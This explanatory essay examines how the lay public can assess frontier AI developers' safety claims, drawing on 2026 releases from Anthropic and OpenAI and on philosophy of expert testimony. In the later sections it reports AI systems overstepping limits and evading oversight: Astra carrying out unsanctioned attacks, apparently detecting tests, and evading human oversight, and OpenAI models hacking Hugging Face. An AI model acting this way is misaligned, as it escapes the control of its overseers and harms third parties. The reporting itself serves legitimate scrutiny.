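# How the public can judge AI developers' safety claims without seeing the technical evidence

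## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what can the public see?

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They then make safety claims, which are public statements that the remaining risk is acceptable or that their safeguards work as described. Most people who hear these claims are members of the lay public, who lack the training or access to assess the technical evidence themselves. The developer knows far more about the model than they do (information asymmetry), and it also earns money from the release.

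On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. A developer uses a system card to report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB stands for chemical and biological, and a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The claim has four parts: what Anthropic tested, what it found, why the findings imply that the model is below the threshold, and why being below this particular threshold is good enough.

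Anthropic described the tests in enough detail for a patient reader to follow them. Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. Separately, biologists paired with experts in language models had 16 hours to work out how crops could resist an engineered pathogen. A biotechnology firm, Dyno Therapeutics, set an RNA sequence design problem that 57 human participants had already attempted. Outsiders cannot rerun any of these tests. The RNA sequences are unpublished, so that no model can have been trained on them, and the attack planners generally used an early variant without safeguards, which Anthropic does not offer to the public.

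The findings are mixed. Anthropic judged that the model performed on a par with the best people in the US labour market on the RNA problem. Seven of the nine participants in the crop exercise thought they could not have finished without the model. The biology experts gave its help a median score of 2. Two of the chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. The public can see these scores but not the sessions that produced them, and a lay reader who had the transcripts could hardly tell whether the help deserved a 2 or a 3.

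Anthropic reached a firm verdict from mixed results by relying on what the human testers reported. The model passed most of the marks set for "notable" capability in the automated tests, which Anthropic treated as necessary but not sufficient. The testers said that the model seldom had new ideas, made over-optimistic plans, sometimes misreported the scientific literature and offered doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anyone can follow that argument, but very few people could judge whether those weaknesses would stop a well-funded team, and they would need to see the testing sessions. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the variant it had tested than in the finished model, so it modestly lowered its confidence.

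The last part of the claim, the level of risk that counts as acceptable, is the least technical and has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic set the threshold itself and has since changed it. The earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the newer one covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic accepts its models may already give such attackers significant help, so the verdict would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic assumes that the model can help people with basic training, and judges that its safeguards keep catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". That wording is easy to understand, but nobody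 can test it without a figure for "low". When Anthropic reached the same CB-2 verdict on its next model in November, the blogger Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but still asked what kind of higher number would have changed it.

### Frameworks, safety cases and the right to decide

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in a similar way. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

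These rules let a developer claim either that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous or that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic makes the first claim about new weapons. OpenAI made the second in September 2026 about its model Astra, which had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, but argued for release on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". To check such claims, a reader needs to know how hard testers tried to get the model to show the capability, or how hard they tried to break the safeguards. A full account of the attempts to break the safeguards would also help the next person who tries.

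A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers all the company's models, comes close to one in its treatment of misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic laid out eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and listed limitations. This format lets readers see which claims the conclusion most depends on. Anthropic granted that many of the other claims fail if the first is false, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He has reviewed many such documents, and he still found several of the supporting claims "hard to evaluate as an outsider".

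Developers also make legitimacy claims, meaning claims that they have the right to make risky decisions, for instance because of how they are governed or overseen. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders supervises the company's framework. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that it had not done so for the August report. These arrangements have no bearing on whether Mythos 5.1 can replace a weapons specialist. A model may be harmless even if nobody outside the company agreed to the risk, and a well-governed company may still misjudge its model. The evidence for legitimacy claims, such as charters, voting rules and records of who used which power, may be confidential, but citizens can understand it without knowing biology.

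### Why developers withhold evidence

Anthropic (2025) said it blacked out passages in a pilot risk report because some would have directly increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

One good reason to withhold evidence is to protect the public, since a full record of a specialist planning an attack with a capable model would contain part of the instructions for carrying one out. Security is another, because an intruder could use a precise account of how a company monitors its models to avoid detection, and a published test stops being useful once models have trained on it. A third is the privacy of the users and contractors whose conversations supply much of the evidence about how models behave in practice, although a company can often protect it by removing names or giving totals.

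Trade secrets mainly protect the company. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5, the model it released in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai. A developer can argue that such details would help less careful rivals catch up. That argument has some force for training methods but very little for a company's record of its own mistakes. Legal risk, which is not one of Anthropic's two stated reasons, gives any company a motive to keep that record short, because a plaintiff or regulator can use a frank account of a failed safeguard.

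Readers of a redacted safety report cannot tell whether a redaction protects them or the company. While preparing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude access to internal documents and had it review the draft. The review, which Anthropic published, included the criticism that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment when it could have printed an abstracted version. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, but it still published the report without the incident. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had shown all the redacted text to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. With this kind of check, the public must still judge whether to trust the auditor.

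### What publication would leave in place

Even if Anthropic published all its safety evidence, the evidence would be no easier to understand. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is already more than 200 pages long, and its central judgements about biology take years of laboratory experience to assess.

Nor would publication make the experts agree. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. It had read a version with five passages that the public never saw, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions, as it recounted in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. With that access and plenty of expertise, METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on which the company relied. (An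 ill-supported conclusion may still be true, so METR's objection does not show that the risk was high.)

The disagreement continued in the autumn. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided that the next model had not crossed the threshold either. Because METR's estimate runs from just under a doubling to well over it, honest people can disagree about the threshold, and reading every page would not settle the question for a layperson.

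### Why experience is a poor guide

Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair does not know whether the old part needed replacing. AI safety is similar, with the added difficulty that the harm may fall on people who never bought or used the product.

One patient's recovery is weak evidence that a treatment works, but medical researchers can compare thousands of patients. They have no equivalent comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. If one hypothetical AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and another has a 0.01 per cent chance, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 with the first and 0.9999 with the second. Such a year is therefore only about 1.01 times as probable with the safer model. This figure,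 called the likelihood ratio, means that a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a model is the safer one. If the years are independent, it takes about 300 of them to raise the ratio to 20, but a developer may replace a model within a year, as Anthropic did when it replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks.

A safeguard can be missing for months without the developer or the public noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and that they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging, so even Anthropic, which knows more about its systems than the public does, did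 not notice. To outsiders, those eleven months looked the same as they would have with the filters on. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, it had rated the risk from its models as very low, and it has since corrected that rating to low.

Users notice smaller faults themselves, such as when a model cites a source that doesn't exist or fails to follow an instruction. Near misses can also change experts' assessments of risk. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The public mostly learns about such incidents when a developer chooses to disclose them.

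### Judging the claim or the claimant

First-order assessment means judging a claim by examining the evidence for it. The lay public cannot do this for the CB-2 verdict, and full publication would do little to change that. Second-order assessment means judging a claim by the competence, honesty and accountability of the people making it. People do this whenever they choose a surgeon, though philosophers disagree about when it is justified.

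The August report shows how second-order judgement might work for an AI developer, and where it might go wrong. Mowshowitz came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic because the company had volunteered its failures, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That is a lot to presume, since readers have to trust the company to some degree before they can count its candour in its favour. The same disclosure was also evidence against the company's competence, because it had left a hole open for most of a year and then rated its own risk without knowing about it. It is unclear whether readers can reasonably judge which developers deserve more trust when so much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

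## Can a person be justified in trusting an expert whose evidence she cannot assess?

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read any of the research. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can be rational. On his account, a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if she has not done the research herself and could not understand it. If a rational person needed her own evidence for everything she believed, the belief about smoking would be irrational, as would most beliefs in a modern society.

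He argued in part that the alternative is absurd, because the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. He also pointed out that experts themselves rely on evidence they cannot assess, so if nobody can know things on trust, physicists do not know much physics. One physics paper he discussed had 99 authors, and about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

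Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good. He allowed exceptions when the layperson has reason to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, will not admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument.

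Hardwig thought that a layperson could spot only the more obvious quacks, and in 1991 he wrote that trust in experts must be "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001) saw this as a kind of scepticism and tried to answer it in *Experts*. He argued that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. A juror who did not see the crime, for example, can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman's answer is close to Hardwig's own formula of 1985. The two differ mainly over how often a novice can get such reasons, which matters most when two experts contradict each other.

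Hardwig also held that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, since the case for a claim gets no stronger when she hears that an expert accepts it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, held that she does have evidence. Probability theory supports Almassi's view. If an expert is more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false, the assertion is evidence for anyone who lacks the expert's data, though it may add nothing for a colleague who has already analysed them.

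Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments

An expert's argument usually contains many statements that a novice cannot check. Goldman called these statements esoteric and the ones she can check exoteric. For example, "This model cannot replace a weapons specialist" is esoteric for almost everyone, while "The company's trustees did not ask for an outside review" is exoteric, at least once the records are public. Because so many premises are esoteric, a novice can seldom accept a conclusion by working through the argument for it.

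She can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, she can infer that the first probably knows more, even though she cannot tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman thought quick and smooth replies might also be a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, because lawyers can coach a witness to sound well informed.

Two later philosophers gave this source even less credit. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubted that it has any substantial weight, since a quack may argue as well as a real expert or better. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expected well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts unless the experts were also skilled debaters. Both are right that fluency is poor evidence of expertise. A speaker's failure to answer an objection is somewhat better evidence for a novice, but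 speakers with a good press office will seldom leave an objection unanswered.

### When do numbers count?

If nine experts out of ten accept a claim, it seems sensible to side with the nine. Goldman used the likelihood ratio to work out when this is right. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person who receives the evidence should multiply her odds on the claim by this ratio.

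Suppose a novice starts from even odds on a claim, and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time tells her it is true. The expert is four times as likely to say this if the claim is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2), so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If three such experts reach the same view independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the probability is over 98 per cent. If the second and third experts merely repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

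The general rule for two experts, X and Y, and a claim H is as follows, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(X and Y believe H | H is true) ÷ P(X and Y believe H | H is false) = [P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)]

The last bracket shows how much Y adds. Goldman imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, whether or not he is right. For a disciple, the last bracket is therefore 1 ÷ 1, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, however many disciples there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees with X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, provided that the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong.

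Y's agreement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. She might run her own experiment, or study X's reasoning closely enough to catch some of the mistakes. Suppose she would endorse X's conclusion 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. Her agreement then raises the odds that X is right from 4 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, whereas a second independent expert's agreement would raise them to 16 to 1.

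Experts can also be dependent without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person who tells it from its head movements. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions were bound to agree with one another. Barnett counts experts as completely dependent if someone who knew how they work could have predicted their agreement with certainty. By the same reasoning, if two people have complementary skills and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two equally reliable people who are merely independent.

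The philosopher David Coady objected in 2006 that even an uncritical follower can add weight to an expert's view. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on her, a newcomer has more reason to rely on her too. Those people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves.

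Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the newcomer thinks that rain is as likely as not, and that the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 80 per cent of the time) or useless (right 50 per cent of the time). When the forecaster predicts rain, the odds on rain rise to about 1.9 to 1. The newcomer then learns that a neighbour has accepted the forecast. The neighbour never looks at the sky, but he would follow a good forecaster with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.3. His trust therefore raises the probability that the forecaster is good from 50 to 75 per cent, and the odds on rain rise to about 2.6 to 1.

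Coady is therefore right that copying can count, but his example doesn't refute Goldman's formula. Because the neighbour chooses forecasters well, he is more likely to agree with a forecast that is right (about 67 per cent) than with one that is wrong (about 47 per cent), so the last bracket is greater than 1. However many such followers vouch for the forecaster, they cannot raise the odds on rain above 4 to 1, the odds her forecast would justify if the newcomer were certain that she was good. Barnett, discussing a student who copies from a classmate he has vetted, attributed the extra weight to the student's good opinion of the classmate. That opinion would count just as much if the student fell ill and never copied the answer.

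A majority's agreement is weak evidence if its members all rely on the same few sources. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he assumed that creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, since a university that awards a doctorate is vouching for the candidate's grasp of the field. The novice then needs a reason to trust the university. Hardwig had noticed the same problem with asking one doctor to recommend another, since the patient then relies on both doctors.

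Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a renowned virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Long disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with campaigners spreading doubt about established science. A novice can use credentials to rule out people who have none, but rarely to choose between two professors.

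It is often easier to find out who pays an expert. Goldman cited a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap suggests that a novice should give less weight to a favourable report if a company paid for it. It does not prove that money distorted the research, because companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs.

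Suppose a sponsor would publish a favourable report on 95 per cent of good drugs and 80 per cent of bad ones, and an unfavourable report on the rest. A favourable report would multiply the odds that the drug is good by only about 1.2 (the likelihood ratio, 95/80), while an unfavourable report would multiply the odds that it is bad by 4 (20/5). An expert's stake therefore weakens the statements that serve her interest, but it doesn't make them evidence for the opposite, and her admissions against her interest keep much of their force.

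Levy replied that everyone has interests. Climate scientists need grants and want prestige, and their opponents accuse them of distorting their results to get both. He did not think the two sides were equally compromised, but he doubted that a novice could establish this for herself. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for funding may get into the habit of overstating their findings to outsiders, and a novice who asks around within the field will hear the same exaggeration from everyone.

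### Track records

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence. To use it, she has to know whether the expert's past answers were right. She can sometimes find out, because a statement can be esoteric (only specialists can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. Goldman's example was a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist could judge it when he was writing, but anyone in the street there will be able to on the day.

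A layperson can also judge experts by their repairs and cures. A driver who has no idea how to fix her car can see that it runs again. Luck is unlikely to explain an expert's repeated success when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor chooses a medicine.

Track records also support some of the other sources. Once a novice has seen that a few experts get things right, she has a reason to trust the people they train and recommend. She can then give some weight to credentials and to agreement among experts without first assuming that the people who award the credentials are competent.

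Many fields offer a layperson little to check. Grundmann noted that history, mathematics and philosophy do not make predictions in this sense, and that scientists confirm many of their predictions in laboratories, where the results mean nothing to a layperson. Sometimes experts cannot agree on what happened. Levy gives the example of the 2008 recession. Some researchers have linked it to thousands of extra suicides and cancer deaths, but others have evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession.

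Even complete and accurate records can mislead people who act on them too soon. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model of a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, predicts the next toss and can see how well everyone else has predicted. In one version, the scientists ranked one another but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses, and the highest-ranked soon tended to be the most accurate. When they also moved their beliefs towards those of the highest-ranked scientists, average accuracy fell and rank became a much poorer guide to who was accurate.

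Early luck explains the result. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and the others start to copy them. Their opinions soon become so similar that later predictions can hardly separate the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to one another, and improved less when half of them chose their informants at random.

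The model is simple and represents scientists rather than the public. Huang also discussed a similar model in which trust builds more slowly, with more encouraging results. The warning applies best to young fields, where records are short and a few early successes attract a large following.

### Should novices stop trying?

Levy went further than the other critics and proposed abandoning the problem. He agreed that people use criteria like Goldman's and that reliable experts do meet them, but he objected that a novice needs expertise to apply them in the cases where she most needs help. To decide whether climate scientists copy one another too much, for instance, she would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert judges questions outside her own field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable.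 Levy argued that a novice who judges a dispute between experts is at least as unreliable.

He concluded that the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the professors they appoint, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people they promote and may have checked their credentials just as carefully. If one of them ends up with true beliefs, it is because she already trusted the right institutions, and telling the other to check credentials will not help.

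His argument is strong for disputes that have lasted for years, especially where one side has paid people to imitate expertise. As he pointed out, if one of the criteria could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. His argument is weaker as a general claim. People who don't trust astronomers can still see an eclipse arrive when predicted, which can give them a new reason for trust. A novice can also learn from evidence that is too weak to settle a dispute. If it moves her from even odds to 2 to 1, she has learned something, although she would not be justified in feeling sure.

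Levy would rather change the environment so that signs of trustworthiness are a better guide to reliability. He compares this to the trade associations and regulations that arose when buyers could no longer know sellers personally. Somebody would still have to decide which institutions deserve the public's trust, and Levy accepts that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse that power. But a citizen would have fewer things to judge and could spend longer on each.

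Grundmann also proposed that laypeople judge an institution rather than individual experts. They would treat working scientists as experts in a minimal sense, and the consensus among them as the best available view. This is reasonable as long as science works properly, meaning it selects trained people, excludes no position, keeps competition open and rewards criticism. A layperson who learns that one of these conditions has failed, as in the race theory of Nazi Germany, one of Grundmann's examples, should withdraw her trust.

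A person can be justified in trusting an expert whose evidence she cannot assess, but how far depends on the case. She has good reason to trust researchers when those in an open and competitive field broadly agree, and when some of their predictions have publicly come true. She has much less reason to trust either of two well-qualified people who have contradicted each other for years when she knows little about them.

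In that situation Hardwig advised the layperson to suspend belief if she can, since her own brief inquiry will not settle a question that years of expert research have left open. This position is reasonable, but it does not tell her what to do. She can suspend judgement about whether something is safe without treating it as safe. For example, a driver who has no idea whether a bridge will hold has a good reason to take another road.

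### One informed speaker with a stake

Goldman's novice listens to two experts who disagree, but someone who hears a frontier developer's safety claim is often listening to only one, because nobody outside the company has seen the same evidence. Critics can attack the reasoning, but they have to take the company's word about unpublished tests. In a debate, the company would probably have an answer to every objection and look like the better expert even if it were wrong.

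Agreement among a developer's employees adds less support for its safety claims than their number would suggest, because they share an employer and may be relying on the same tests. An outsider could have predicted much of their agreement. METR came closer to being a rival expert when it criticised part of Anthropic's risk report, but it could do so only because Anthropic had let it see the unredacted text.

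If one of two experts is biased by a stake in the answer, the novice can turn to the other. With a single biased expert, she can only give the claim less weight, which may leave her little better informed than before. Track records help her judge claims about what a model can do, since users may soon find out whether those claims were right. They help very little with claims about catastrophe, because a year without one is weak evidence of safety.

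Hardwig defends deference to experts but allows a layperson to refuse it on some grounds, including an expert's financial stake, so she need not believe an AI developer's safety claim. Her refusal does not show that the claim is false. How strongly the claim supports the model's safety depends on what the company would have said if the model were dangerous. If it would have given the same assurance, she has learned nothing about whether the model is safe. If it would probably have delayed the release or admitted the danger, the assurance is substantial evidence of safety. She can look for evidence of what the company would have done in how it behaves and who can hold it to account, and philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson have proposed signs of honesty and responsibility that laypeople could check.

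## Which signs of trustworthiness can a layperson check in an AI developer?

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) addresses a problem for democracies: laws on matters such as pollution should follow the science, but most citizens cannot assess it. Anderson argued that citizens can instead judge whom to believe, and that a high-school education and web access are enough to do so. She proposed four tests: whether the speakers are experts, whether they are honest, whether they respond to their critics, and whether the trustworthy experts agree.

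For expertise, she drew up an eight-step scale that runs from laypeople, through science graduates and people with doctorates in other fields, to the leading scientists in the field in question. Trust should rise along the scale, most steeply over the last three steps, which cover active researchers. A layperson can place almost anyone on the scale by looking up their degrees, publications and prizes.

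Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picked figures and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. She set a high standard for honesty because someone who reports only some of what they believe can mislead people without saying anything false.

Anderson called the third test "epistemic responsibility". People fail it if they refuse to share their data or methods for no good reason, take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts, or keep repeating a claim that others have refuted. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Anyone can see that he hasn't answered. If he had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but passed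 this test, because his reply would have had the form of an answer.

A layperson can check whether experts agree by looking for reviews of the research, surveys of specialists and statements by bodies such as national academies. Anderson advised people to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then accept it, even if a few scientists dissent or turn out to have cheated.

### The climate example

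Anderson tried her tests on climate change, using only the first few results of a Google search and pages prominently linked from them. She needed only Wikipedia, which led to a review of published papers in which 75 per cent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, none rejected it, and the other 25 per cent dealt with methods or ancient climates. It also led to a survey in which 97 per cent of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

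The same search showed that a petition rejecting the consensus had little expert support. More than 31,000 people had signed it, but only about 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a relevant subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400 and found one active researcher.

The two sides also responded differently to criticism. After critics attacked a reconstruction of the past thousand years of temperatures, one of its original authors corrected the errors and published new work based on better data. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors in the original but upheld its main result. The critics ignored all of this and kept alleging fraud.

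Climate change was a favourable case for Anderson because the search was easy. Thousands of scientists had worked on it for decades and published their results, and volunteers had already summarised the dispute on Wikipedia. Even so, Anderson conceded that many Americans who could have made this search still rejected the consensus.

McKenna, in *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, objected that the tension is harder to resolve than she supposed. Policy should follow the evidence, but it also needs broad public acceptance to be legitimate, and some ways of winning acceptance may be undemocratic. Better information often fails to change minds. In a 2019 survey that McKenna cites, conservative Republicans who knew more about science were slightly less likely than other conservative Republicans to accept that humans cause most climate change. Marketing methods often work better, such as saying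 "carbon offsetting" instead of "carbon tax" or choosing a messenger who shares the audience's politics. McKenna thought that using such methods carefully need not stop people from thinking for themselves, but left open how much intellectual independence is worth.

The objection is stronger for companies, because their marketing departments can win trust whether or not the companies deserve it. A poll that found high public trust in a developer would not show that anyone had applied Anderson's tests.

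### Applying the tests to a developer

A frontier developer easily meets the standard for expertise, since it employs leading researchers and has better access to its own models than anyone else. But its knowledge has gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week later. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biological filters were off. Expertise also doesn't cover every part of a safety claim. Whether a "low" risk of catastrophe is low enough is a value judgement, and Anderson held that scientists have no special authority on value judgements.

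Every developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the models it assesses. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The conflict gives a layperson good reason to discount what developers say about safety, but no reason to believe one developer over another.

Selective reporting is a more useful sign, because some developers can do it more than others. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was much more resistant than its predecessor to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a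 good call*). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently outside one.

Both findings can be true, since a model can resist malicious users and still overstep on its own initiative. Someone who had read only about the jailbreaks would have formed too favorable an impression of the model. But OpenAI had also disclosed the other problem, warning that Astra could at times evade human oversight, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A layperson can compare such accounts without understanding the tests, as long as someone outside the company has published one.

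Anderson's rule about sharing data is harder to apply. Under it, withholding data counts against people only if they do so "for no good reason", and readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the reason was good.

A layperson can more easily check whether a developer answers specific criticism. METR published its objections to part of Anthropic's February risk report, and anyone can look for a reply to each one. But a company with good writers will rarely just repeat itself, as Anderson's denier did. Anthropic passed her test of form when it called the criticisms in Claude's review of its August report fair, but it still left out the incident that the review had said it could include. A layperson should therefore also ask whether the company changed anything after the criticism, such as a number, a test or a decision.

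A layperson cannot find a consensus on an unreleased model, because the only people who have studied it are the developer's staff and perhaps a few outsiders the company invited. More outsiders can test it after release, but they may not have long. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, whereas climate scientists had decades to reach agreement. By Anderson's advice, a layperson should usually suspend judgement about a new model's safety.

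Laypeople can apply Anderson's checks for misleading statements and unanswered criticism to AI developers. Her tests of expertise and conflicts of interest give much the same result for every developer, and there is seldom an expert consensus to compare their claims with.

### What is a favourable report worth?

Like a drug company's favourable report on its own product, a developer's favourable safety report is weak evidence, because a developer with an unsafe model would often publish one too. Suppose a developer with a safe model has a 95 per cent chance of publishing a favourable report, and a developer with an unsafe model has an 85 per cent chance, because its tests may miss the danger or its managers may play it down. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. A reader who gave the model a 50 per cent chance of being safe before seeing the report would raise that to about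 53 per cent.

An unfavourable report is three times as probable if the model is unsafe (15 per cent against 5), so it would lower her confidence that the model is safe from 50 per cent to 25. A longer favourable report would not help her much if both developers could easily write one.

A layperson can look for things that an untrustworthy developer would find difficult or expensive to do, which economists call costly signals. Brundage warned in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024) that developers would find these signals hard to give, because the information that would prove a system harmless may also compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. He was encouraged by nuclear arms control, in which rival states agreed to let each other's inspectors into weapons facilities.

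### Promises kept and promises changed

A public promise gives a layperson something to check later. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight of these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

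The scores measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security could have scored zero by not disclosing it. The scores show that the public often had no way to find out whether a company had kept its promises, but not that 11 companies broke theirs.

Safety frameworks are easier to check because they tie actions to thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. A layperson can see that the announced action fits the published rule, but has to take the company's word for what it paused.

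Developers also write these rules and can change them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can compare the two versions and see that the new threshold is harder to cross. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

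A company may have good reason to change its safety rules, since early rules are often vague and companies learn from using them. A layperson can still check whether the company announced the change, what reason it gave, if any, and when it made the change. If a company relaxes a rule just as a model is about to break it, the rule did little to constrain the company, and she should expect less of its other promises.

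### Admissions and incident reports

People rarely invent facts that damage them, so an admission against interest is usually stronger evidence than a boast. OpenAI's statement about Astra's hacking ability looks like such an admission, because it led to more testing and a delay, but calling a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capability to customers and investors.

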